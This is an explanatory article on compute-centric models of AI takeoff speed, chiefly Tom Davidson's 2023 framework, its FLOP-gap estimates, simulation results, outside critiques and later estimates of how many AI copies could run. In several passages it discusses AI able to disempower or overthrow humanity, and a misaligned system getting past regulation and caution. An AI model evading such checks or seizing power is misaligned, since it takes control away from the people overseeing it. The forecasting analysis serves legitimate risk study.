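# Compute-centric takeoff models: how fast AI could improve once it does expert-level AI research

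## What exactly is being estimated?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves between two stated levels of capability, such as from being able to do a fifth of the economy's mental work to being able to do all of it. Compute-centric models estimate it by treating capability as a product of computing power and the quality of the software that uses it, and by counting AI's own contribution to research on both. Tom Davidson published one such model in 2023, while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He described one of its implications in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a short essay published the same year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He thinks that less than a year after AI matches human experts at AI research, "AI could improve to the point of being able to easily ..."

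Davidson called this a best guess and admitted that the size of the speed-up is hard to know. The forecast also assumes that AI reaches expert level, whenever that happens, and that the companies that own it then use it for AI research. He wrote that they could choose not to, though they would be strongly tempted.

### When the clock starts

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Computing one prediction from the text so far is called a forward pass. Training means adjusting the weights until the predictions are good, which is slow and expensive. Running the model means using the finished weights, which takes about one forward pass per token.

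Davidson counts AI as expert-level when each forward pass produces as much useful output as 0.1 seconds of a human expert's thought. A copy producing ten tokens a second would then match the output of one expert, and 300 such copies would match a laboratory of 300 researchers.

This is a strict standard. A crowd of weaker AIs, thinking together for much longer than a person would, might produce results as good as an expert's, but Davidson would still not call them expert-level, because each piece of their thinking is worse than an expert's. A company could in principle use a great deal of computing power to publish excellent AI-written research before the period he is estimating begins. He also expects weaker AI to have been speeding up research for some time before then. However, nobody knows how to measure the value of a tenth of a second of expert thought, so people may still disagree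 about whether AI has met the standard well after it has.

### The unit of progress

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training takes so many that researchers count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Davidson took an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4 and calculated that a single forward pass, which produces one token, would need about 10¹². Training therefore takes about thirteen orders of magnitude more computation than producing one token, so a company with enough computing power to train a model can also run a great many copies of it.

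Raw FLOP counts don't capture improvements in algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) therefore measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a lab gets ten times as many chips and its software needs a tenth as many operations for the same result, its effective compute rises a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, also describes software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and credits better data as well as better algorithms.

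The unit puts chips, money and ideas on a single scale, but it relies on a substantial assumption. Davidson supposes that some amount of computing power, perhaps a vast amount, would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and that later discoveries only reduce the amount needed. (AGI here means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.) Anyone who thinks AGI requires an idea that no amount of 2020-style training could replace has a reason to reject the framework, whatever its numbers.

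### Three stretches of time

Davidson has given a figure for each of the intervals below, and it is easy to quote one as if it were another.

| From | To | Davidson's best guess in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could automate 100% | About three years |
| AGI | Superintelligence | Less than a year |
| Expert-level AI research | AI able to overthrow humanity easily | Less than a year |

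Most of Davidson's work concerns the climb from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate 100%. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so it includes a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak. His *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind the summary, weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI counts as able to automate a task only if the necessary changes to software and working habits would be profitable and would take under a year if an organisation made them a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone now doing the task. Davidson admits that the 20% mark is fairly arbitrary, but AI at that level could add around $10 trillion a year, since about half of the world's roughly $100 trillion output pays for labour.

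The step from AGI to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, begins roughly where that climb ends. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used "takeoff" only for this later step, which causes some of the confusion. Davidson gave this step less attention because he thought people disagreed more about how long AI would spend below human level while already having huge effects.

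The interval in the 2023 essay has different start and end points from either of these. Its starting point requires only that AI be skilled at AI research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post to the draft report, Davidson (2023) expected AI research to be automated before the wider economy because there is plenty of code to learn from, the work seldom requires handling physical things, and researchers will want to automate the job they know best.

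Davidson believes that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely also disempower humanity permanently. He also expects that AI will probably be able to do more than 85% of cognitive tasks before it can disempower humanity. These views place the capacity for a takeover close to full automation, and perhaps short of superintelligence. The essay describes more capable systems, which are far beyond human experts and could *easily* overpower everyone.

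No simulation determines which level of AI is enough for a takeover. Davidson says his model can forecast things like GDP growth or the share of research that AI could automate, but not, for example, the arrival of AI that would kill everyone if misaligned. The less-than-a-year claim combines a modelled rate of progress with an unmodelled judgement about how much progress a takeover requires, so someone could accept the rate and doubt the judgement.

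### What AI could do, what it does, and when

All three figures concern capability. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes this from impact, the effect AI actually has on the world, which can grow more slowly or more suddenly than capability. Regulation and caution might keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades. Or they might keep it out until a misaligned system, one pursuing aims its makers did not intend, gets past them, and AI's impact would then rise abruptly after years of little visible effect.

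Davidson guessed that, if AI remains aligned, its abilities would take about three years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks, but its actual use would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95%. He gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. He expected a much shorter delay between ability and use in AI research, because companies using AI for their own work face fewer regulations and have a strong incentive to move quickly.

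Economic statistics therefore give poor warning of a takeoff. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls economic growth overrated as a measure for these questions, and Davidson, who does report GDP figures, agrees that they may lag far behind dangerous capabilities. His preferred measures, such as the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, track the right thing, but no statistical office publishes them.

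*AGI is not a milestone* uses the same distinction to criticise such forecasts. It argues that worries about catastrophe often conflate capability with power, and that the effects of a system's properties depend greatly on the environment people design around it. This objection has little bearing on the climb from 20% to 100%, which is at least nominally about what AI can do. It applies much more to "able to overthrow humanity", because whether an AI meets that description depends as much on humanity's defences as on the AI. An AI that could succeed against badly secured computers and laboratories might fail against well-guarded ones.

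A fast takeoff need not be an early one. One forecaster may expect expert-level AI research in 2028 and another in 2050, and both can accept that something far more dangerous would follow in less than a year. If the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because AI good enough to speed up research arrives earlier and has longer to help. In Davidson's model, shortening the climb from 20% to 100% by two years delays the arrival at 100% by about three years. But if AGI turns out to be easier to build than expected, it comes earlier and the takeoff is also faster.

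### Where the question came from

The underlying argument is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the explosion unquestionable, but his argument doesn't specify its speed and would hold equally well if each round of design took a week or a century.

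In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further improvement an AI gets from putting its improved abilities back into improving itself, a quantity he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron led. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. The Chicago pile reached a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which was slow enough to manage because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the example illustrates two quantities that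 any model of AI improving AI has to specify: how much further improvement each round produces, and how long a round takes.

Yudkowsky also sketched how much the outcome varies under different reasonable-sounding assumptions. If exponentially more computing yields only a linear gain in ability, as it does for many problems in computer science, self-improvement fizzles out. If AI instead joins the economy much as clever people always have, a view he roughly attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, growth accelerates gradually, though perhaps until world output doubles in a year or less. His case for an intelligence explosion relied on human evolution, which produced large gains in intelligence without exponentially greater effort, even though the creatures involved could not redesign their own brains. Davidson has described his model as one possible way to quantify this dispute.

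Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different argument in 2018. Because a worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than a good one, he expected AI somewhat short of human level to come first, and to already be transforming the world when its successor arrived. In the text that he and Yudkowsky later debated passage by passage, he wrote that they disagreed mainly about the period before superintelligence. He also proposed a test by which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

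"Slow" is relative here. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against a recent rate of around 3%. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that even a perfectly smooth process can fail the test. Suppose AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. When AI output equals human output, the economy is twice its original size. Four years earlier, AI output was a little over 1% of human output, so the economy grew by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, just short of doubling. In the following year it doubles, reaching four times its original size.

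Takeoff could be fast without being discontinuous. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress arrive at once, and finds no convincing argument to expect a large one. Davidson mostly agreed, putting about 6% on a leap of more than ten years' progress around the human level. But he gave a 15% chance that the climb from 20% to 100% would take under a year even if progress were fully continuous. He thought effective compute in the largest training runs would probably grow more than fivefold each year during that climb, and could grow a hundredfold. A thousandfold increase would take a little over four years at the lower rate and eighteen months at the higher one.

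Davidson was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had been reassured by the even steps between successive GPT models and suggested imagining human-genius AI in the 2030s and "world-killers" in the 2040s. Davidson accepted that the steps were even but expected them to come much faster once AIs were doing the research.

To work out how much faster, he started from a forecast of dates. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (usually called Bio Anchors), Cotra (2020) estimated when transformative AI would arrive using three factors: the computing power needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, the algorithmic progress that lowers this requirement each year, and the growth of training runs as hardware improves and companies spend more. The forecast date is when the largest training run meets the falling requirement. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* instead treats the requirement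 as a separate question and lists three trends: better algorithms, cheaper computation and greater willingness to spend.

The requirement was by far the least certain part. Cotra used the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, then considered six interpretations of how much computation had gone into "training" it. The trends looked firmer because computing power had grown at a constant rate for many years, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts, and planned data centres looked likely to sustain that rate. Davidson still modelled when growing training runs would meet a falling requirement, but he didn't assume steady rates. In his model, research spending drives progress in both software and chips, and AI takes over a rising share of that research well before it can do everything.

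## How does the 2023 model turn computing power into a takeoff time?

Davidson calculates takeoff time as you would a journey time, by dividing distance by speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. The speed is how quickly effective compute grows in the world's largest training run.

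Davidson works through an example in his *Takeoff speeds report* in which the gap is six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run grows at 30% a year, computing per dollar at 40%, and software efficiency at 40%. These rates are continuously compounded, so they add up to 110%. Training runs then gain a little under half an order of magnitude each year and cross the gap in about thirteen years.

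Davidson's best guess is that the compute gap is a factor of 10,000. With the algorithms of 2020, he supposes, a training run of 10³² FLOP would produce AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and one of 10³⁶ FLOP would produce AI that can do all of them. The speed of crossing this gap is harder to calculate because it rises as AI takes over part of the research. Davidson therefore needed a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI programmed for him.

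### How wide is the gap?

Nobody had trained either system, so all the evidence was indirect. Davidson began by setting an upper limit on the gap. The largest training run he knew of in mid-2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so if AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap can't be more than about twelve orders of magnitude. He also doubted that a run 300 times larger would be enough for 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to about nine.

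To get an estimate within those limits, he looked at how much AI had improved with scale. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he credited better algorithms with another factor of three, so effective compute grew by about two and a half orders of magnitude. Having used both models, he guessed that going from AI that can do 20% of language tasks to AI that can do all of them would take roughly two more improvements of that size, or five orders of magnitude. He cut this to four because researchers had since found better ways to divide computation between larger models and more data, so the same improvement would now take less computation.

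Comparing different tasks gives a similar answer. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT-style models on a set of benchmarks and found that reaching 90% on the hardest would take four or five orders of magnitude more training compute than on the easiest. Davidson lowered this a little for the same reason as before, then added two orders of magnitude because jobs vary far more than language tests do. In Go, the range from an intermediate amateur to the world champion seems to span only one to three orders of magnitude of compute. But Go is one game, and AI could cross the human range there while remaining very poor at most paid work.

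Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. Davidson concluded from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, or roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. If AI models gained as much from size as people do, a model ten times larger would cross the gap. Training compute rises with roughly the square of a model's size, because a larger model needs more computation for each piece of data and also needs more data. A tenfold increase in size therefore requires about a hundredfold increase in training compute, which makes the gap two orders of magnitude. Davidson described this extrapolation as heroic. It also depends on treating intelligence as a single quantity, and he noted that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an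 IQ of 45 can't do mentally.

The comparison with animals is even looser. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees'. If that difference is enough to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them, the gap is only one or two orders of magnitude. If a rat could do 20% of tasks after suitable breeding, which Davidson thought was "not crazy", the gap would be four to six orders of magnitude.

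Horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors, is how much a model must do before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. If a second of work is enough to judge a model on the tasks that AI automates first, but AGI has to learn from year-long projects, then each lesson for AGI takes about 30 million times as much computing power. That alone would make a gap of seven and a half orders of magnitude. Davidson expected a less extreme difference and gave the argument little weight, since people dispute whether the concept is useful.

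The other is that partly automating a job is hard. An AI that can write a presentation from a plan in a particular format is little help if nobody produces such plans. Davidson imagines an economy with 100 small tasks, in which every job requires 90 of them and no employer can hand over part of a job until AI can do 80 of the 90. As AI learns the small tasks one by one, almost no work is automated for a long time, and then partial and full automation arrive close together. Firms could reorganise work to suit weaker AI if they had decades to do it, but a takeoff of a few years wouldn't give them enough time.

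| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Davidson's weight (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for different kinds of task | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement with scale at one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

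Davidson's overall guess of four is a compromise between evidence from machines, which suggests about five, and evidence from brains, which suggests two or three. He would not be surprised by one or by eight. His guess is higher if AGI is harder to build, rising from two or three if AGI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms to five or six if it needs 10³⁸ or more.

### How fast do training runs grow?

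Davidson splits the effective compute in the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

All three depend on investment, which he expected to accelerate once governments and large companies "wake up" to how much AI could be worth. When he wrote, the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, and he thought systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions to annual output. In the simulation, the wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

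Spending on the largest training run can rise because the world makes more chips or because one developer uses a larger share of them. Davidson assumed that total chip spending would grow 22% a year, doubling about every three years. He based this on industries that had expanded quickly. Revenue at the chipmaker TSMC had grown 14% to 29% a year, and munitions output in the Second World War had mostly grown 20% to 45% a year. But chips have a much more complicated supply chain than munitions, and a chip factory takes two to five years to build.

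The share can rise much faster. Davidson thought the largest run might eventually use a tenth of a year's worldwide computing, for instance by occupying 30% of all chips for four months. That left room for a rise of three or four orders of magnitude in 2022, and he expected one or two to remain by 2030. He assumed that the share would grow at about 75% a year until it reached the limit. (His summary describes this as a tripling every year, but the rate it gives, 72%, is only about a doubling.)

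This part of the model can produce a very fast takeoff without any help from AI researchers. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, a single company could buy most of Nvidia's output for a year, make its training run 100 times larger and cross the whole gap. The surest way to prevent this would be to enlarge training runs early, while AI is still weak, leaving no room for such a leap later. Davidson stopped short of recommending this because larger runs might also draw investors' attention sooner and bring AGI forward by years.

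He used past data to estimate how much research had improved chips and software. Each time the total ever spent on chip research doubled, FLOP per dollar had doubled about five times. He guessed that after the wake-up, annual spending on chip research would grow at 17% a year, up from about 5%. He based the 17% on American defence and space research after the war and on the research budgets of fast-growing chip companies. If total past spending also grew at 17%, FLOP per dollar would double every nine or ten months. But the total includes decades of earlier spending, so in his model its growth rate takes more than ten years to catch up with that of the annual budget. Meanwhile, FLOP per dollar doubles about every three years at first, then gradually faster.

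Software has no such drag, but the data are poor. Davidson chose 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of total research. Progress on a standard image-recognition test implied twice that, but he halved it because researchers get much clearer feedback on such a test than they would on an AGI that nobody has yet built. Later estimates vary widely. With his figure and software research growing at 25% a year, efficiency grows at 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

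Together these rates add about 0.7 orders of magnitude to the largest run each year at first, and about 0.4 once the share of the world's chips stops rising. If the rising share covers one of the four orders of magnitude, the other three take seven and a half years at 0.4 a year, which Davidson rounds to eight. This is roughly how long takeoff would last if people built ever better AI but used it only for demonstrations. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, the same calculation gives two or three years.

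### What happens when AI does part of the work?

If AI does half the tasks in a laboratory, the increase in research output depends on whether a surplus of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, one input can easily replace another, as blue pens can replace red ones. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output. For example, a builder who has run out of mortar gains little from more bricks.

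Davidson treats research, and the economy as a whole, as a large number of equally important tasks, and combines them with a standard formula:

total output = [average of (output on each task)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

His best guess is ρ = −0.5, so σ is two thirds and unfinished tasks hold the others back. He called the evidence for this estimate only weakly relevant.

Suppose AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks. The people who used to do them move to the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *x*) times as much human effort. If AI does just enough to keep up, output on every task rises by that factor, and so does total output. This is the minimum increase, because Davidson doesn't count a task as automated until AI can keep up with people on it.

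The total reaches its maximum when AI does an unlimited amount of the automated tasks. Because ρ is negative, an unlimited amount raised to the power ρ is zero, so the automated tasks contribute zero to the average. The human tasks contribute (1 − *x*) × [1/(1 − *x*)]^ρ. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives a total of 1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ), which is 1/(1 − *x*)³ when ρ = −0.5.

So automating half the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. The factor of 2 comes from people putting twice as much work into the other half, and unlimited AI can multiply output by at most another 4. Automating 20% of tasks gives between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% gives between 4 and 64. The upper figures are very sensitive to σ. For automating half the tasks, the maximum would be 4 if σ were 0.5 and 32 if it were 0.8.

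Davidson's guesses for AI research are near the bottom of these ranges. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects AI to have automated between 20% and 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research by the time it can automate 20% of those in the wider economy. He thinks automating 20% would speed up research about 1.3 times and automating 40% about 1.8 times, while the formula allows up to about 2 and 4.6. Most of the gain he expects at this stage therefore comes from people concentrating on what AI can't do, and little from vast numbers of AIs. He gave a 15% chance that the speedup would be smaller than 1.3 times and a 30% chance that it would be larger than 1.8 times.

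These multipliers apply to the amount of research done in a year. Discoveries still get harder to make, so a laboratory that doubles its effort will also use up the easier ideas sooner.

Davidson's model assumes that only equipment can do a fixed share of tasks, however many people or AIs are available. He guessed, "wildly" by his own account, that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would multiply the world's output about sixfold and chip research about a hundredfold. In software research, the equipment is the computing power for experiments. Whether a shortage of it would hold back progress later became one of the main disputes about such models.

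AI automation has little effect at first. In a simplified version of the model with σ equal to 1, AI's contribution to the growth of software research is the share of tasks it does multiplied by the growth of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI has to do a quarter of the tasks before it adds as much as the 25% growth in human research. The threshold is also about a quarter for chip research, and about 45% for spending on chips. Stronger bottlenecks would raise all three thresholds somewhat.

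The Full Takeoff Model moves forward in small time steps. At each step, the program calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and works out which tasks AI trained on that scale can do. It checks whether there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. It then divides people, equipment and AI between software research, chip research and the rest of the economy, calculates how much each has progressed, and starts the next step. More effective compute produces AI that can do more tasks, and it also allows more copies of AI to run on the tasks AI can already do.

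There is usually enough computing power to run plenty of copies of a trained AI. On Davidson's best guesses, the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time it had trained one. He therefore thought developers might be able to automate everything without first training a full AGI, by letting a weaker model think for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and choosing the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. Davidson thought such methods could make the necessary training run ten to a thousand times smaller. Including them in the simulation brought full automation forward by about five years.

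### From eight years to three

The simple calculation, which assumes no help from AI, gave a takeoff of eight years. In the simulation, further frictions lengthen this to twelve years, such as the delay between designing a chip and producing it, and the time it takes for new chips to add to those already in use. Allowing AI to do research and other work makes takeoff about two and a half times faster, reducing it to five years.

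Those figures use a single best guess for every input. Davidson and Epoch AI also ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations, drawing each input at random from a range between a cautious and an aggressive value. They made related inputs move together and discarded values that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. The median gap fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude, because a wide gap is impossible when AGI is easy to train. That reduced the median takeoff to about four years. Many of the simulations also made AI research easier to automate than other work, which reduced the median to about three years.

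| Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 10th percentile | 20th | Median | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, whole economy | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Monte Carlo, AI research and chip research only | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Monte Carlo with easier AGI, whole economy | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own beliefs, whole economy | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

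All the figures assume that full automation happens by 2100. Takeoff within research looks slower only because it is measured from an earlier point, since AI can often automate 20% of research some time before it can automate 20% of the economy.

Progress in these simulations is smooth but speeds up sharply at the end. Ten years before full automation, software efficiency typically doubles every 2.9 years. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, about every ten weeks. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, where the height changes little from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still dangerously steep.

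Davidson's own beliefs have the same median as the simulations but a wider spread. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, which the simulation can't represent. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays in gathering data, putting AI to use and moving people to new work. He did not account for developers deliberately holding back because of catastrophic risks.

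The third row of the table shows the effect of lowering the estimate of the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ FLOP, which some people considered high. When he repeated the analysis with a median of about 10³¹, the typical takeoff shortened to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. A lower requirement shortens takeoff because the gap has to be smaller, and because AI reaches the 20% mark while the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips, which leaves developers more room to increase that share.

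The training requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for having many researchers work at once, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. These all mattered more than ρ and the scope for replacing training with longer thinking. Estimates of the two most influential inputs rely most on analogies with brains and impressions of early language models, so better statistics on chip budgets or factory construction would do little to narrow the range.

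### Objections to the model

Davidson's model ranks all tasks on one scale, so more effective compute always lets AI do a larger share of them, in a fixed order. He gave a reason to doubt this himself, which is that machines may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in farming, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. If AI reaches 20% of today's tasks in a similar way, the remaining 80% could take decades. The model can allow for this by widening the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. It has no good way to represent AI that is very good at mathematics but poor at judging people, except by making research as a whole easier to automate than other work.

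The history of games also gives some reason for caution about Davidson's model, which has AI crossing the human range in most paid work in a few years. AI Impacts found that AI took decades to get from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson replied that investment in game-playing AI grew slowly and that AI wasn't helping with the research. The relevant range is also narrower than beginner to champion, since the model is about paid work and beginners aren't paid to play chess.

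*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, which Trent Kannegieter published with Davidson's encouragement, is the most detailed outside critique. Kannegieter accepted the central feedback loop, in which better AI attracts investment and speeds up research, but gave five reasons to expect it to run more slowly. Most of them concern the date of full automation, which could be delayed without lengthening the time between 20% and 100% automation.

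One of the five was that no amount of additional compute would let the models of 2020 reason abstractly. He pointed out that GPT-4 solved 33% of a set of visual puzzles on which people scored 91%. AI has since moved far beyond the failures he listed. That doesn't prove Davidson right about the models of 2020, because the later systems used new methods as well as more compute. Davidson counts every new method as a reduction in the compute needed, so his framework can fit almost any success after the fact. A long period in which more compute and ordinary research made no difference would count against it.

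Kannegieter also noted that the equation for effective compute leaves out data. He worried that AI-written text would fill the internet and degrade the material for training later models. Copyright lawsuits and publishers withdrawing their archives could shrink the supply further, and much expert knowledge has never been written down. He suggested that these problems could cause years of delay but offered no calculation. Davidson had listed the omission among his model's limitations and admitted that high-quality data, unlike software and chips, was not doubling every one to three years. He thought data could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers could get more of it. Kannegieter agreed that a breakthrough in artificial data would help, provided the data stayed faithful to the real world.

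The simulation deploys AI as soon as it is good enough and there are chips to run it. In reality, weaker AI would take time to spread, so it would speed up research later than in the model, and takeoff would be slower. But if better AI also spreads more quickly, its effects could be concentrated near the end. Davidson expected only short delays in adopting AI for AI research and chip production, the areas that matter most for the feedback loop.

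Kannegieter's doubts about economic growth also apply to the automation formula. Davidson's minimum of 1/(1 − *x*) requires AI to produce at least as much as the people it replaces, but automation can be profitable even when output falls. Kannegieter imagined a trader who earns a bank $150,000 a year and is paid $100,000. A program that earned $140,000 and needed no salary would be worse at the job, but the bank should still replace him. Kannegieter added that displaced workers often don't find equally productive jobs. American telephone operators who lost their work to automatic exchanges were much more likely than others to be in lower-paid jobs ten years later. He thought automating half of all tasks might multiply output by 1.5 at first, while the formula gives at least 2.

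The trader example weakens Davidson's model less than it seems to. In the model, a task counts as automated only when AI's total output exceeds what people used to produce, and a bank can run many copies of a cheap program. The objection is stronger for work that more copies can't improve, such as a surgeon's decision. The point about displaced workers is hard to answer for the economy as a whole, but it matters less within an AI company, where researchers can move to the unautomated parts of their own projects.

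Kannegieter's most precise objection concerned the penalty for having many researchers work at once. Competing teams duplicate each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others. Davidson raises research effort to the power 0.7, so ten times as much effort produces about five times as much progress in a given year. Kannegieter argued that the study Davidson cited supported a power nearer 0.1, so ten times as much effort would produce only about 1.3 times as much progress. With the model's best-guess settings, this change delays full automation from 2040 to 2045.

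A commenter tried other settings and found a delay of only two or three years. The commenter also questioned whether the penalty applies at all when AI makes existing researchers faster, since a team whose members all work at twice the speed is no more crowded than before. Davidson had already noted in his report that past data determine only the combined effect of this penalty and the returns to research, so anyone who assumes a harsher penalty must also assume higher returns for the model to fit past progress. Changing the penalty alone therefore exaggerates the delay.

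The last of the five reasons was a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimated that losing TSMC's factories would set AI back about 20 months, the time another company would need to catch up. The simulation doesn't include wars or other shocks, and an invasion partway through takeoff could lengthen it considerably.

### Letting investment respond

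Davidson chose by hand how fast investment grows, with one set of rates before the wake-up and another after it, regardless of what the spending is likely to earn. He called these assumptions "hacky" and listed the model's omission of investors' incentives as a limitation. This is a serious weakness because so much of the progress in the model depends on spending. A company might spend far more than the fixed rates allow if it expected its next system to be worth trillions, or less if its last system had been a disappointment. Davidson thought his assumption for chip research might be too cautious, because budgets could jump before settling into steady growth.

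Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) addresses this directly. It is an integrated assessment model, a type of simulation used in climate economics that joins a technical process to a model of the whole economy. It keeps a compute-based account of AI development and a framework for automating tasks, and adds a model of economic growth. Investment in this model is endogenous, meaning that the simulation determines how much people invest and the user doesn't have to supply a growth rate. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion but don't rule out a sudden boom in AI spending.

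Epoch AI designed *GATE* mainly to explore AI's effects on the economy, and an interactive version lets users try different assumptions and policies. Its results depend less on a guess about when the world will recognize AI's potential, and more on how investors behave and how much it costs to build quickly, both of which economists have studied in other industries.

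## How much would research speed up if AI could replace the researchers?

Davidson's forecast starts from the number of AI copies a company could run on the chips it used for training. In his essay for Planned Obsolescence, he estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run it on about 300,000 tasks at once, and that two generations later the number would be in the tens of millions. A company with a few hundred researchers would then multiply its research staff by about 100,000.

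### Counting the copies

Davidson assumed that GPT-4's training lasted four months, or about 10 million seconds. To perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, the chips must have run at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, the same chips could produce about 3 million tokens a second. That is enough to work on 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each, the rate at which an expert-level copy matches one person.

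He then supposed that each new generation would have ten times as many weights and learn from ten times as much data. Training would take 100 times as much computation, but producing each token would take only ten times as much, because the extra data affects only training. If training still lasted four months, the company would need 100 times the computing power, which could run ten times as many copies. That makes 3 million copies in the next generation and 30 million in the one after, which is 100,000 for each of 300 researchers.

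Davidson called these future models GPT-5 and GPT-6. Both were hypothetical, and they are not the models that OpenAI later released under those names.

### How well has the count held up?

The real GPT-5 probably took less compute to run than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that it used 1 to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, while Davidson's hypothetical GPT-5 would have needed 10¹³. Epoch AI estimated from reports about OpenAI's chips and traffic in 2025 that the company could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 220 million a second. That is enough to run 22 million tasks in parallel at ten tokens a second each. OpenAI could therefore run Davidson's tens of millions of parallel tasks one model generation earlier than in his scenario.

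It is much less clear how many experts those tasks are worth. Under Davidson's definition, an hour of expert thought equals 36,000 tokens. On software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed people doing, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, or roughly 3 to 28 times as many. On that basis, OpenAI had between 2.4 million and 24 million "digital workers". Using the speed of human thought instead gives 80 million, and dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain gives about 100,000. Epoch AI combined the first two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

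Models use so many tokens partly because developers now get better results by letting them reason at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains that if a new model reaches a given ability by using 100 times as much computation per task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the first day. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace.

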